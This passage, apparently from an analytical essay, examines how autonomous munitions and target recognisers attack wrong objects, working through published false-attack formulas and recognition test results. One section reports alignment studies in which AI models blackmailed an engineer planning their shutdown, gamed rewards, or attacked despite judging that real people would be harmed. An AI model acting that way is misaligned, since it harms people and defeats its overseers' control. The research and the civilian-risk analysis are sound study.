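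Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement each begin at 1 while diversity and well-being each begin at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. But the system's objective is still improving, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two have fallen to zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Designers who checked the system only while the total was rising would have concluded that their objective was good.

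"Attack trucks" leaves out the lives of civilian drivers, much as the recommender's objective leaves out well-being. But the theorem doesn't describe a single munition, which has no resources to shift between attributes. It would be more relevant to planning software that controlled hundreds of munitions, had orders to destroy as many trucks as possible and could choose the regions and hours itself. Such software might well send the munitions to busy civilian roads, where trucks are plentiful and not hidden under nets. Its choices could move further from what the commander wanted as it got better at destroying trucks.

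Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain for the person. They concede that this is difficult, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unlisted. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. A recommender can meet the speed condition if its designers review it often. An explosion is too sudden to meet it, so any review of a munition's objective has to come before the attack.

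A loophole is a different problem from an over-inclusive instruction. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system scores well by satisfying the letter of its objective in a way that defeats the purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes. A system has to search fairly well to find such tricks, but a munition that attacks the first truck it finds is only following its instruction in the most ordinary way.

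One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine that the system acts at random within its instructions. A boat that steers at random is very unlikely to find the high-scoring circle, so the gaming disappears, but a munition that picks at random among the trucks in a region still hits civilian trucks in proportion to their number.

Optimisation can turn a very small error in an objective into a complete failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. The stated reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state one twentieth of the reward for the goal. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long wait before it can earn anything again, so the policy with the highest average score is to stay at the intermediate state. Over-inclusion in a target description doesn't magnify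 errors in this way. If a tenth of the specified set lies outside the intended set, and the weapon finds all members of the specified set equally easily, about a tenth of its hits on that set will be wrong. This harm is easier to predict because somebody can estimate it by counting what is in the region, but making the weapon less capable doesn't remove it.

### Agents that work out what somebody meant

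Unlike traps and munitions, many newer AI systems do not follow descriptions literally. A large language model asked to plan the removal of cats from a nature reserve would probably ask about pets or assume they were off limits. If machines can infer the purpose of an instruction, bad wording might matter much less.

The evidence partly supports this objection. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's AI models to behave well under temptation. Their tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut the model down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining very similar temptations. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

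They then produced new examples in which the model also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation as it declined. This reduced the rate to about 3%. The model declined in both sets, so the added reasons seem to account for most of the difference.

In a third training set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, with no temptation for the model itself. Training on this set matched the best result from the temptation examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

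Training on specific cases can fail the way a description written for one place can. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the controlled experiments. Kutasov and colleagues add that they tested a limited set of situations, ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

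Understanding the purpose of an instruction doesn't reveal who owns a particular object. A model might correctly infer that its instructor wants pets left alone, but if all it can detect is the outline of a cat, it can only decline to act or ask someone. Declining would still be better than firing at whatever matches, as the Felixer does, but the model would have to decline very often in places where feral cats and pets mix.

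Information about a target's identity helps only if the agent's objective gives it weight. If a trap can read the microchips that vets put in pets, but its objective counts every dead cat as a success, the reading makes no difference. It can prevent a shot only if the objective also counts a dead pet as a loss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed a cybersecurity test from the UK AI Security Institute and found that an AI model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model can act against its own answer because it concludes during the task that the people aren't real, as this one often did, or because its objective gives the harm too little weight relative to the task. In either case, a more detailed description of the target might not protect anyone.

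## How false attacks increase with the area and time searched

A single-use munition that attacks without requesting confirmation or aborting will strike the first object it identifies as a target. Its chance of hitting the right object therefore depends on how many wrong ones it encounters first. The truck example did not account for this because it counted every report in a region, as if the munition always completed its search.

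Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the probabilities of false attacks in the early 2000s. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) analysed a munition that searches for one target among objects that resemble it. They wanted to raise the chance of hitting the target while limiting attacks on everything else. Their formulas also give the chance that a search of a given size ends in an attack on the wrong object.

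### One munition and one target

The munition sweeps a rectangular region and scans each spot once. The region contains one target, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and scattered false targets, which are objects that could fool the recogniser. Nothing on the ground moves. The munition attacks as soon as it reports a target, rightly or wrongly, and the search ends.

The calculation needs these quantities:

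- *α* is the false-target density, the average number of false targets per unit of area.
- *w* is the width of the strip that the sensor covers, *v* is the munition's speed and *T* is the duration of the flight, so *wvT* is the area searched.
- *n* = *αwvT* is the average number of false targets in that area.
- *p* is the true-report rate.
- *q* is the false-report rate, which here applies only to false targets.

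The letters *n*, *p* and *q* are shorthand. Kish and colleagues write *p* as P_TR and *q* as 1 − P_FTR, where P_FTR is the chance of correctly dismissing a false target.

Each meeting with an object has one of four outcomes:

| | The object is the target | The object is a false target |
|---|---|---|
| The munition reports a target and attacks | *p* | *q* |
| The munition reports a false target and flies on | 1 − *p* | 1 − *q* |

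A less strict recogniser has a higher *p*, but its *q* rises too. Kish and colleagues describe this trade-off with a curve:

*q = p ÷ (c − (c − 1)p)*

The number *c* measures how well the recogniser separates targets from false targets. Rearranging the equation shows that the odds of reporting a target are *c* times the odds of reporting a false target. If *c* is 1, the recogniser cannot tell them apart. Kish and colleagues assume that *c* is 100 in all their examples, rather than measuring it for any sensor. Even at that value, the recogniser can avoid all false reports only by reporting nothing.

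The formulas follow from the order of events. Suppose the munition has covered a fraction *s* of the region. It has passed *ns* false targets on average, each with a chance *q* of triggering an attack, so the chance that none has done so is e^(−*qns*). To attack the target, the munition has to reach it before attacking anything else and then recognise it. Averaging over every position the target might have gives:

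*chance of attacking the target = p × (1 − e^(−qn)) ÷ (qn)*

The munition finishes the sweep without attacking only if it overlooks the target and correctly dismisses every false target. The chance of this is (1 − *p*) × e^(−*qn*). In all other cases it attacks a false target:

*chance of attacking a false target = 1 − chance of attacking the target − (1 − p) × e^(−qn)*

In the first example, *n* is 25, and the munition is most likely to hit the target when *p* is 0.723. At that setting, it attacks the target in 53.5% of searches, a false target in 31.8%, and nothing in 14.7%. A less strict recogniser lowers the chance of hitting the target, because the munition more often destroys itself on a false target first.

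Kish and colleagues then require that no more than 20% of searches end in a false attack, which lowers the best achievable chance of hitting the target to 48.3%. In every hundred searches, the cap prevents about twelve false attacks but also about five attacks on the target. That looks like a good trade unless the target is exceptionally important. Most of the affected searches now end with no attack.

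### The same munition over a larger area

Kish and colleagues did not publish a comparison of different areas for this example, but their formulas make one easy to calculate. The comparison here varies the size of the region and keeps the sensor, the false-target density and the single target the same. With *p* at 0.723 and *c* at 100, the false-report rate is 0.723 ÷ (100 − 99 × 0.723), or about 0.0254.

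Take a region twice the original size, so that *n* is 50:

1. *qn* is 0.0254 × 50, or about 1.272, and e^(−1.272) is about 0.280.
2. The chance of attacking the target is 0.723 × (1 − 0.280) ÷ 1.272, or 40.9%.
3. The chance of attacking nothing is 0.277 × 0.280, or 7.8%.
4. The chance of attacking a false target is what remains, 51.3%.

The same steps for other areas give this table. Its last column gives the chance of a false attack when the target is not in the region, which is 1 − e^(−*qn*).

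| False targets expected | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing | Attacks a false target if the target is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.9% | 7.7% | 24.4% | 11.9% |
| 25 | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% | 47.1% |
| 50 | 40.9% | 51.3% | 7.8% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 26.2% | 71.6% | 2.2% | 92.1% |

The recogniser's accuracy is the same in every row. It rejects more than 97% of the false targets it encounters, yet in the largest region the munition attacks one in nearly three out of four searches. True and false attacks become equally likely when the region holds about 40 false targets. Doubling the area less than doubles the chance of a false attack, because a munition can attack only once.

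A false attack is considerably more likely when no target is present, because the search then continues until the munition makes a false attack or its flight ends. When a target is present, the munition sometimes hits it before reaching an object it would have attacked by mistake. Operators may launch loitering munitions without knowing whether a target is present, so the last column is at least as relevant to them as the others.

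The false-target density depends on the place and on the object sought. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) multiplies this density by the false-report rate to get the expected number of false attacks per square kilometre. He expects that number to be much lower for a munition seeking a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one seeking a command van near a highway intersection. He reports that, in earlier analyses, this number was the most important factor in whether such munitions succeed. In his example of a 50-square-kilometre search for a single target, the chance of success starts to drop quickly once the number passes 0.01 per square kilometre, or half a false attack over the whole region.

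### When a larger area does not matter

The table is based on the assumption that enlarging the region adds false targets but no more targets. Kish and colleagues also consider a region where both are scattered at random, with ten false targets for every target. In their example, the munition searches an area containing an average of 5 targets and 50 false targets. With *p* at 0.513, it attacks a target in 79.3% of searches and a false target in 16.1%.

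Doubling that area would raise false attacks only to 16.9%, and enlarging it further would barely increase them, because the munition is almost certain to attack something either way and the mix of objects it meets stays the same. Enlarging the area is dangerous when it adds wrong objects faster than right ones. This often happens when a commander starts where the enemy is most concentrated and extends the region outwards.

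In Kish and colleagues' third case, the attacker has a rough position for a single target, and the munition searches outwards from it in rings. The target is probably near the centre, while false targets are equally dense everywhere. With *p* at 0.788 and a search radius of 5 units, every search ends in an attack, 61.5% of them on the target and 38.5% on a false target.

A search radius of 1 unit covers one twenty-fifth of the area but still contains the target 86% of the time. By the same formulas, the munition would attack the target in 56.8% of searches and a false target in 25.1%. Searching the rest of the region therefore adds fewer than five target attacks per hundred searches and more than thirteen false ones. Kish and colleagues also tried capping false attacks at 20% while keeping the large radius and a fixed sensor setting. They could meet the cap only by making the recogniser so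 strict that the munition hit the target in 5.7% of searches.

### Longer searches

Time matters in these formulas only because a longer flight covers more ground. Kish's doctoral dissertation, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (2005), repeats the first example with units. The munition meets 50 false targets an hour and flies for half an hour. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) mentions a planned American search munition that could cruise for 45 minutes. At the same 50 false targets an hour, this munition would meet 37.5 of them, and the chance of a false attack would be 43%.

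A loitering munition also spends much of its time over ground it has already scanned. Suppose that each scan of a shed has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a truck, and that the munition scans the shed once on each of 30 circuits. If the scans are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. In a region with 25 such sheds, at least one false report would be almost certain by the thirtieth circuit. A false-report rate per scan is therefore of little use for estimating the danger to a particular shed unless the number of scans is also given.

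But the looks are unlikely to be independent. Whatever makes a shed resemble a truck on the first circuit, perhaps its length or a flat roof, is still there on the second. If the errors depended entirely on the shed, the recogniser would mistake one shed in a hundred for a truck on every look and never mistake the other 99. The chance of a mistake would then still be 1% after thirty looks. The true figure is between 1% and 26%. Jacques notes that recognisers work better from some angles than others, so a munition that sees the shed from a new side on each circuit has some new chances to misidentify it.

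Jacques works through a milder case of such correlated errors. Three kinds of harmless object make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the total, with false-report rates of 5%, 10% and 20% respectively, which average 10%. If one munition has reported an object falsely, the object is more likely to be of the kind that is most often misreported, and the chance that a second munition also reports it falsely rises to 14.5%. If the first munition dismissed the object, the chance falls to 9.5%.

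The same arithmetic applies to two looks by one munition if the errors depend only on the kind of object. Over 30 looks, the chance of at least one false report would be 87%, compared with 96% if every look were independent and had a 10% false-report rate. This correlation lowers the risk from repeated looks, but not enough to make long searches safe.

It also makes a second report less useful, because a harmless object mistaken for a target once is more likely than others to be mistaken for one again. Suppose a munition attacks only after two consecutive reports that an object is a target. If errors were independent, a harmless object would pass this check 1% of the time (10% of 10%). With Jacques's figures, it would pass 1.45% of the time, which is 45% more often.

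### Objects that arrive after launch

Each new object adds a chance of error, even when errors on the same object are highly correlated. Suppose a valley contains five harmless vehicles and no target at launch, another 20 harmless vehicles arrive by road each hour, and the munition looks at each vehicle once with a 1% false-report rate. After *t* hours, the expected number of vehicles it has looked at is 5 + 20*t*, and the chance of a false attack is 1 − e^(−0.01 × (5 + 20*t*)).

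The chance of at least one false attack is 5% if the munition meets only the vehicles present at launch. It rises to 22% after one hour and 84% after nine, the Harpy's advertised endurance. A perfect count of the valley's vehicles at launch would include only 5 of the 185 that the munition could eventually meet. Vehicles arriving by road add far more to the risk than those already there, and a wider search region usually contains more roads.

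Kish assumes throughout his dissertation that targets and false targets stay still, although he acknowledges that moving targets exist and will need to be addressed. Later work on search partly addresses them. *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* (2026) lets both the searchers and the target move, and studies when a search can guarantee detection despite false alarms. But it attributes imperfect perception to sensor limits, jamming and communication noise, not to the presence of many similar objects, such as vans on a road.

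### Several munitions

The chance of a false attack by one munition cannot exceed 100%, but the expected number of false attacks grows with the number of munitions. If a hundred munitions each meet the 20% cap exactly, the expected number is 20. Correlated errors do not change that number, because expected values add whether or not the errors are independent, but they do change where the attacks fall. If every munition that passes over a particular shed misidentifies it as a target, several attacks may hit that shed instead of several different sheds.

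Jacques describes the simplest way to use several munitions against one target, which is to divide the region among them. If four munitions equally divide the region from the table with 100 false targets, each searches a quarter of it, and only one quarter contains the target.

| | One munition | Four munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target is attacked | 26.2% | 53.5% |
| Expected number of false attacks | 0.72 | 1.73 |
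| Chance of at least one false attack | 71.6% | 89.9% |

Each munition now searches a small area, which improves its individual results, but the total number of false attacks more than doubles because three of the four munitions are searching where there is no target. A commander who looked only at the doubled chance of hitting the target would probably approve of this arrangement. The increase in false attacks is one reason a limit on area alone is not enough, and the ICRC has asked states to limit the scale of such operations as well as their duration and geographic scope.

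### How far to trust the figures

The formulas depend on false targets being scattered at random, with no tendency to cluster. In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a master's thesis that extends the same research, Rosario (2007) defends this as a reasonable model when nobody knows where the false targets are. Researchers in other fields make similar assumptions. *Intermittent Information-Driven Search for Underwater Targets* (2019) assumes that false detections are equally likely everywhere at sea.

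Vehicles and buildings cluster in villages, farmyards and car parks. Because of this clustering, the random-scatter formula somewhat overestimates the average risk of a false attack across many searches, but badly underestimates the risk in the worst of them. Suppose that half of all regions contain no false targets and half contain 50, which keeps the average at 25. With the sensor from the first example, the average chance of a false attack is about 26%, compared with the 32% that the formula gives. In the regions with 50 false targets, the chance is 51%.

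A planner who knows where false targets cluster can allow for them. In a hypothetical case from Kish, analysts have a map of false-target density across a region. The commander wants more than a 50% chance of attacking the target and less than a 30% chance of attacking anything else. The analysts find that no setting of the recogniser meets both requirements and that extra warheads do not help. This finding gives the commander a reason not to launch on those terms.

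The assumption that planners know the density is harder to defend. Kish and colleagues say that all the relevant numbers can come from the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, and Rosario calls such information "readily available". An order of battle lists an enemy's units and equipment, so it may help with decoys, but it doesn't cover delivery vans, school buses or sheds.

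Rosario's remedy is to overestimate the number of false targets. If planners assume more than there really are, the chance of a false attack stays below whatever cap they set. This is sensible, but planners need a rough idea of the true number to know what would be an overestimate. If they set the recogniser to meet the 20% cap for 25 false targets but the region holds 50, the chance of a false attack is 35%.

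Rosario also reports that a computer simulation agreed closely with the formulas, and that a fellow student reproduced the setting with a remote-controlled car whose camera looked for coloured shapes. Jacques had earlier found differences of less than 6% between his formulas and a simple simulation. These checks make mistakes in the algebra unlikely. They are weaker evidence that the formulas describe real battlefields, because the simulations scattered their false targets in much the way the formulas assume. Schulz had used the formulas to check the Air Force's simulator, MultiUAV, and Rosario then used a later version of that check to support the formulas.

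The number of false attacks in these calculations also doesn't measure harm, because an attack on a rock counts the same as an attack on a hospital. Rosario's first concern is that a false attack wastes a munition, though he adds that the object might be a hospital. Kish opens his dissertation by imagining the headlines after an autonomous vehicle destroys a school bus full of children.

### Civilian objects of the right class

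The most serious weakness is that Kish's calculations use one false-report rate for everything that is not a target, including objects of the same class as the target, such as civilian trucks. His definition of a false target covers non-combatants as well as decoys and objects of little value. In the first example, this means that the munition dismisses a civilian truck as reliably as it dismisses a shed, more than 97% of the time.

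A truck recogniser would report a civilian truck as a target 72.3% of the time, the same rate as for a military truck. Civilian trucks therefore belong in the "target" column of the two-by-two table, even though nobody is allowed to attack them. Each one adds as much risk of a false attack as about 28 ordinary false targets (0.723 ÷ 0.0254).

The formulas can accommodate this. If the region contains *m* civilian trucks on average, also scattered at random, *qn* becomes *qn* + *pm* throughout. The results for the first example, with its 25 ordinary false targets, are:

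| Civilian trucks expected | Attacks the target | Attacks a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 39.5% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 82.8% |

Adding a single civilian truck worsens these figures slightly more than doubling the search area does. With five such trucks, removing every shed and other lookalike from the region would lower the chance of a wrong attack only from 83% to 80%. A planner who entered the five trucks as five more false targets, making 30 in all, would calculate that chance as 37% instead of 83%.

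Jacques comes closer to addressing this. He notes that if an attacker wants one specific target among others of its kind, the others add to the density of false targets. He also expands the two-by-two table to give each kind of non-target its own column and error rates, and suggests using it to estimate harm to civilian vehicles. A column for civilian trucks would supply the right error rate, but planners would still need a current count of the trucks.

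## Why false-alarm rates from tests do not hold in the field

The search formulas require a false-report rate, which planners can usually get only from a test. Testers take sensor images of ground where they know the position of every target, run the recogniser on the images and count the false alarms, meaning reports that match no target. That count depends on what else is in the images, and the region a munition later searches will contain different things.

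### Three ways to count false alarms

Testers can divide the number of false alarms by the area of ground, by the number of images, or by the number of objects that the recogniser might have mistaken for a target. Only the figure per object is a false-report rate. As in Jacques's calculation, multiplying it by the number of candidate objects per square kilometre gives false alarms per square kilometre. Multiplying that by the ground that one image covers gives false alarms per image. Two recognisers with invented numbers show how far the measures can diverge:

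| | Recogniser A, tested in a desert | Recogniser B, tested on farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate objects per km² | 10 | 200 |
| Ground covered by one image | 5 km² | 0.5 km² |
| False alarms per km² | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| False alarms per image | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| False-report rate per object | 1% | 0.2% |

Recogniser A looks four times better than B when false alarms are counted by area, but B looks two and a half times better when they are counted by image and five times better by object. If A kept its 1% rate on the farmland, it would produce 2 false alarms per square kilometre, twenty times its test figure of 0.1. Researchers call everything in a scene that isn't a target "clutter". A buyer could not foresee this increase from the test figure without also knowing how much clutter each place contains.

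Clutter is hard to measure. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, notes that testers often divide an image into target-sized tiles and count each tile as one chance of a false alarm, which makes little sense if part of the image is sky. Software that measured how target-like a scene is would have to tell targets from clutter, which is the task the recogniser is built to do. A scene that is hard for one recogniser may also be easy for another. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) lists the lack of a reliable measure of clutter among the technology's main limits. Simulated scenes are a poor substitute for real ones. In work that Ratches cites, a recogniser found about as many targets in simulated images as in real ones, but its false-alarm rate was very different.

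The false-alarm rate also depends on how testers count. A rock in a video can count as thirty false alarms a second, or as one. Testers must also decide how to score a recogniser that reports the civilian version of a military truck. The chapter gives the options of scoring the report as correct, as a false alarm, or as a "don't care" object that has no effect on the score.

The choice of test objects also affects the result. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study by the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, gives the example of a test that tells boys from girls by height. The same test would appear to work far better if the boys came from a basketball team and the girls from a gymnastics team.

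### How finely a recogniser sorts

Researchers divide target recognition into increasingly specific levels. In Ratches's examples, detection separates a possible target from the background, classification distinguishes a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, recognition distinguishes a tank from a truck, and identification distinguishes an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. "Fingerprinting" singles out one particular vehicle, such as the car used to plant a bomb. Programmes differ in how they use these terms.

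Broad classes of vehicle are easier to identify correctly than specific models. The difference between tracks and wheels shows up even in a poor image, while two models of truck may differ only in small details that mud, cargo or a raised hatch can change. According to Dougherty, separating large vehicles from natural clutter is much easier than separating a particular set of large vehicles from all the others.

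But a coarse class also contains more civilian objects. "Wheeled vehicle" covers cars and buses, and "truck" covers the dairy's truck, while a specific model of army truck may have few civilian owners. Suppose the 20 military trucks in the invented large region are all one model, and civilians there own 10 trucks of that model and 190 others. Suppose also that a recogniser for that model reports 70% of the trucks of that model and 5% of other trucks. It would report 14 military trucks, 7 civilian trucks of the same model and 9.5 other civilian trucks. About 46% of the reported trucks would be military, compared with 9% for the class "truck".

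This large improvement depends on the recogniser being as accurate in the field as in the test. If it mistook 30% of the other trucks for the army model instead of 5%, the military share would fall to 18%. Some non-targets that fit the broader class can still be mistaken for the narrower one, so narrowing the class protects their owners only as well as the recogniser can tell the models apart.

### The Lincoln Laboratory tests

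Some of the best-documented tests used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Novak, Owirka and Netishen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory tested a three-stage recogniser on 5 km² of clutter and 339 targets, about half of them under radar camouflage (*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, 1993).

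| Stage | What it does | False alarms per km² after it | Camouflaged targets still in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | Picks out spots much brighter than their surroundings | 30 | 82% |
| Discriminator | Rejects natural objects by their texture | 3 | 75% |
| Classifier | Rejects whatever matches no stored image of a tank, armoured personnel carrier or howitzer | 0.3 | 70% |

The later stages cut false alarms by a factor of 100 and lost few targets. The system found every uncamouflaged target, but the researchers had set its thresholds on those same targets, so this wasn't an independent test. In 5 square kilometres, a rate of 0.3 per square kilometre amounts to one or two false alarms, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. To verify a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre, according to the textbook chapter, testers would have to identify every object across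 an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

Even a true rate of 0.3 would be thirty times the rate at which a single munition's chance of success starts to drop quickly in Jacques's example. The test results also depended on the radar. When Novak and colleagues repeated the test with one polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) instead of a combination of three, the system found only 24% of the camouflaged targets at the same false-alarm rates. *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance of a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Halversen and colleagues, 1995) notes that most organisations test their own software on one set of data from one sensor, which makes direct comparisons difficult.

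### The Air Force study of 2005

The Scientific Advisory Board's study drew on tests in which independent evaluators ran several developers' software on images withheld from the developers. The images contained 12 types of target and 15 other vehicles. When the software found 90% of the targets, it produced about one false alarm per square kilometre from clutter. At a stricter setting that found half the targets, the rate fell to about 0.02.

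The results for other vehicles were much worse. At the 90% setting, the software reported half of the non-target vehicles as targets, and 90% of those about the size of a target. The figure of one false alarm per square kilometre excludes these errors because it covers only clutter. At that 90% rate, if a square kilometre contained 20 civilian vehicles of about the right size, the software would report 18 of them as targets, in addition to the one false alarm from clutter. Dougherty observes that most development and testing failed to examine how well recognisers reject such vehicles.

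The study concluded that no single advance would greatly improve ATR in the near term, and that ATR could aid human judgement but not replace it. It found that ATR was not yet ready for fully autonomous weapon release, but was more promising for guiding a weapon in its final approach, after a person has chosen the target and narrowed the search area.

People's false-alarm rates don't transfer reliably to the field either. *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers* (Silk, 1995) analyses experiments in which people searched images for military vehicles. In one experiment, about 85% of the images contained exactly one target. For some sets of images, researchers kept the backgrounds identical but altered the targets to look less like military vehicles. People missed more of the altered targets and reported more false ones. Silk's explanation is that they had learned to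 expect one target per image. In these experiments, people's expectations affected false alarms much more than the amount of clutter did. A soldier who has been told that enemy trucks are in the valley might make the same kind of mistake.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

For decades, researchers have compared SAR recognisers on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that US military research agencies collected in the 1990s. In the standard test, developers train a neural network on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. The best networks now identify about 99% of the vehicles correctly.

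A network can do well on a radar vehicle-recognition test without any image of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, so the ground around a vehicle can reveal which vehicle it is.

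Researchers have warned about this since 2004. Shaya summarises a 2023 paper in which Li and colleagues measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter each contribute to a network's output. In another experiment that Shaya describes, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers blanked out the clutter in the test images. Part of that fall may come from the blanking itself, because the network had not been trained on blanked images. Shaya avoided this problem by blanking the training images in the same way.

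The vehicle alone is also enough for a high score. Shaya's network reached 98.5% with everything outside a square around the vehicle blanked out. A network could therefore score 99% by relying mostly on the vehicle or by relying heavily on the ground. The difference matters when the network has to work somewhere else.

### New scenes, angles and sensors

By 2025, developers of SAR recognisers had begun to regard MSTAR as too easy. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which proposes a new recogniser, calls the dataset insufficient for judging current ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (*ATRNet-STAR*, 2025) replaced it with a much larger set of images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. They tested ten recognition methods, first under the same mix of conditions as in training and then with one condition changed. The table gives the best result any method achieved in each test, where guessing would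 score 2.5%.

| What changed between training and testing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the radar's view: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in testing | 43.1% |
| Scene: sandstone and bare soil in training; city, factory and woodland in testing | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar viewed the vehicle | 29.0% |

A change of scene or angle lowered scores far more than a change of frequency band. The method that scored 96.4% under familiar conditions scored only 19.5% in new scenes, so a buyer could not have used the test under familiar conditions to choose the best method for a new place. A new sensor can still reduce performance. Dougherty mentions a programme that updated its sensor between development and production, after which the recogniser performed worse with the reference images that the programme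 had collected at great expense.

These figures are not false-alarm rates, because every image contained a vehicle and the recogniser had to name its exact model. Mistaking one truck for another counted as an error, but it would not affect a munition set to attack all trucks. Errors would probably rise less for a recogniser that only had to sort vehicles into broad classes. But if the target is a narrow class, such as one model of army truck, confusing models is the error that puts civilian trucks at risk.

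Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on the new images to measure how much of the drop in accuracy was due to the background. The background alone gave 63.3% accuracy in familiar scenes but 6.9% in new ones. In new scenes, the network was 30.8% accurate when shown only the vehicle and 22.8% accurate when shown the whole image, so the background was causing errors, as Liu and colleagues had suspected.

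But removing the background recovered only 8 points. A network that used only the vehicle still scored just 30.8% in new scenes, down from 94.7% in the training scenes. Shaya's square left some ground around most vehicles, so the background may explain slightly more than those 8 points. Much of the remaining fall probably comes from changes in the vehicle's own image. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings can hide part of a vehicle from the radar, while nearby trees add their own echoes.

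More general training did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network, so it was picking up more information from the ground. In new scenes, it scored only 16.8%. Shaya warns against ranking the two networks on this result, since Liu and colleagues found the opposite order.

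A change in viewing angle lowers accuracy even when the scenes are familiar. Shaya trained networks at some viewing angles and tested them at others, using the same amount of training data each time. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, although a larger collection might. Since the viewing angle is always known, Shaya suggests that the system should refer an image to a human analyst when the system's reference images come from too different an angle.

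### Vehicles that are not on the list

A standard recogniser relies on the closed-set assumption that every object belongs to one of its training classes. It scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score, so a network trained on the ten MSTAR vehicles must label a school bus as one of ten military vehicles. An open-set recogniser can also output "unknown", usually when even the best match is poor.

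In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) tested a recogniser that held reference images of ten military vehicles. They measured how well it rejected unknown vehicles by showing it two that were not among the ten, a Humvee and an M35 army truck.

| Size of the smallest detail in the radar image | Humvee images rejected | M35 images rejected |
|---|---|---|
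| 0.3 m | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 m | 25% | 95% |
| 1.0 m | 9% | 69% |

Coarser images made rejection much harder, but the difference between the vehicles is just as notable. At 0.5 m, the recogniser rejected nearly all the truck images but only a quarter of the Humvee images, mostly because it mistook the Humvee for an armoured personnel carrier. No single false-report rate describes both vehicles, and a test using only the truck would have made the recogniser look very safe.

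Rejecting poor matches also makes the recogniser miss some targets. Even with the sharpest images, it labelled 15% of the images of a T-72 tank with fuel drums on its back "unknown", because its reference images showed a T-72 without them. A commander could find more of these tanks by accepting poorer matches, but the recogniser would then accept more unlisted vehicles too. When Novak and colleagues sharpened the images by computer, the recogniser rejected 94% of the images of the two unlisted vehicles, up from 88%, and missed fewer of the T-72s.

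Newer work has tested rejection less directly. Liu and colleagues call the ability to reject new classes essential in open environments, but none of their seven test settings includes a vehicle type that was missing from training. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how a modern recogniser would handle an unlisted vehicle.

Shaya studied a related gap, in which a network was trained on images of 30 vehicle models at the test angle and of 10 others only at a different angle. When the two angles differed by 45°, the network identified the 10 models correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% for a network trained without images of any model at the test angle. The first network labelled 89.5% of the images of the 10 models as one of the other 30, while random guessing would have done so 75% of the time. It seems to have learned to label any image from the test angle as one of the models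 it was trained on at that angle. The network could not answer "unknown", so the result applies to closed-set recognisers, and an open-set one might do better.

Even perfect rejection would not protect the dairy's truck from a munition set to attack trucks, because the truck belongs to a listed class.

### What better recognisers and combined sensors repair

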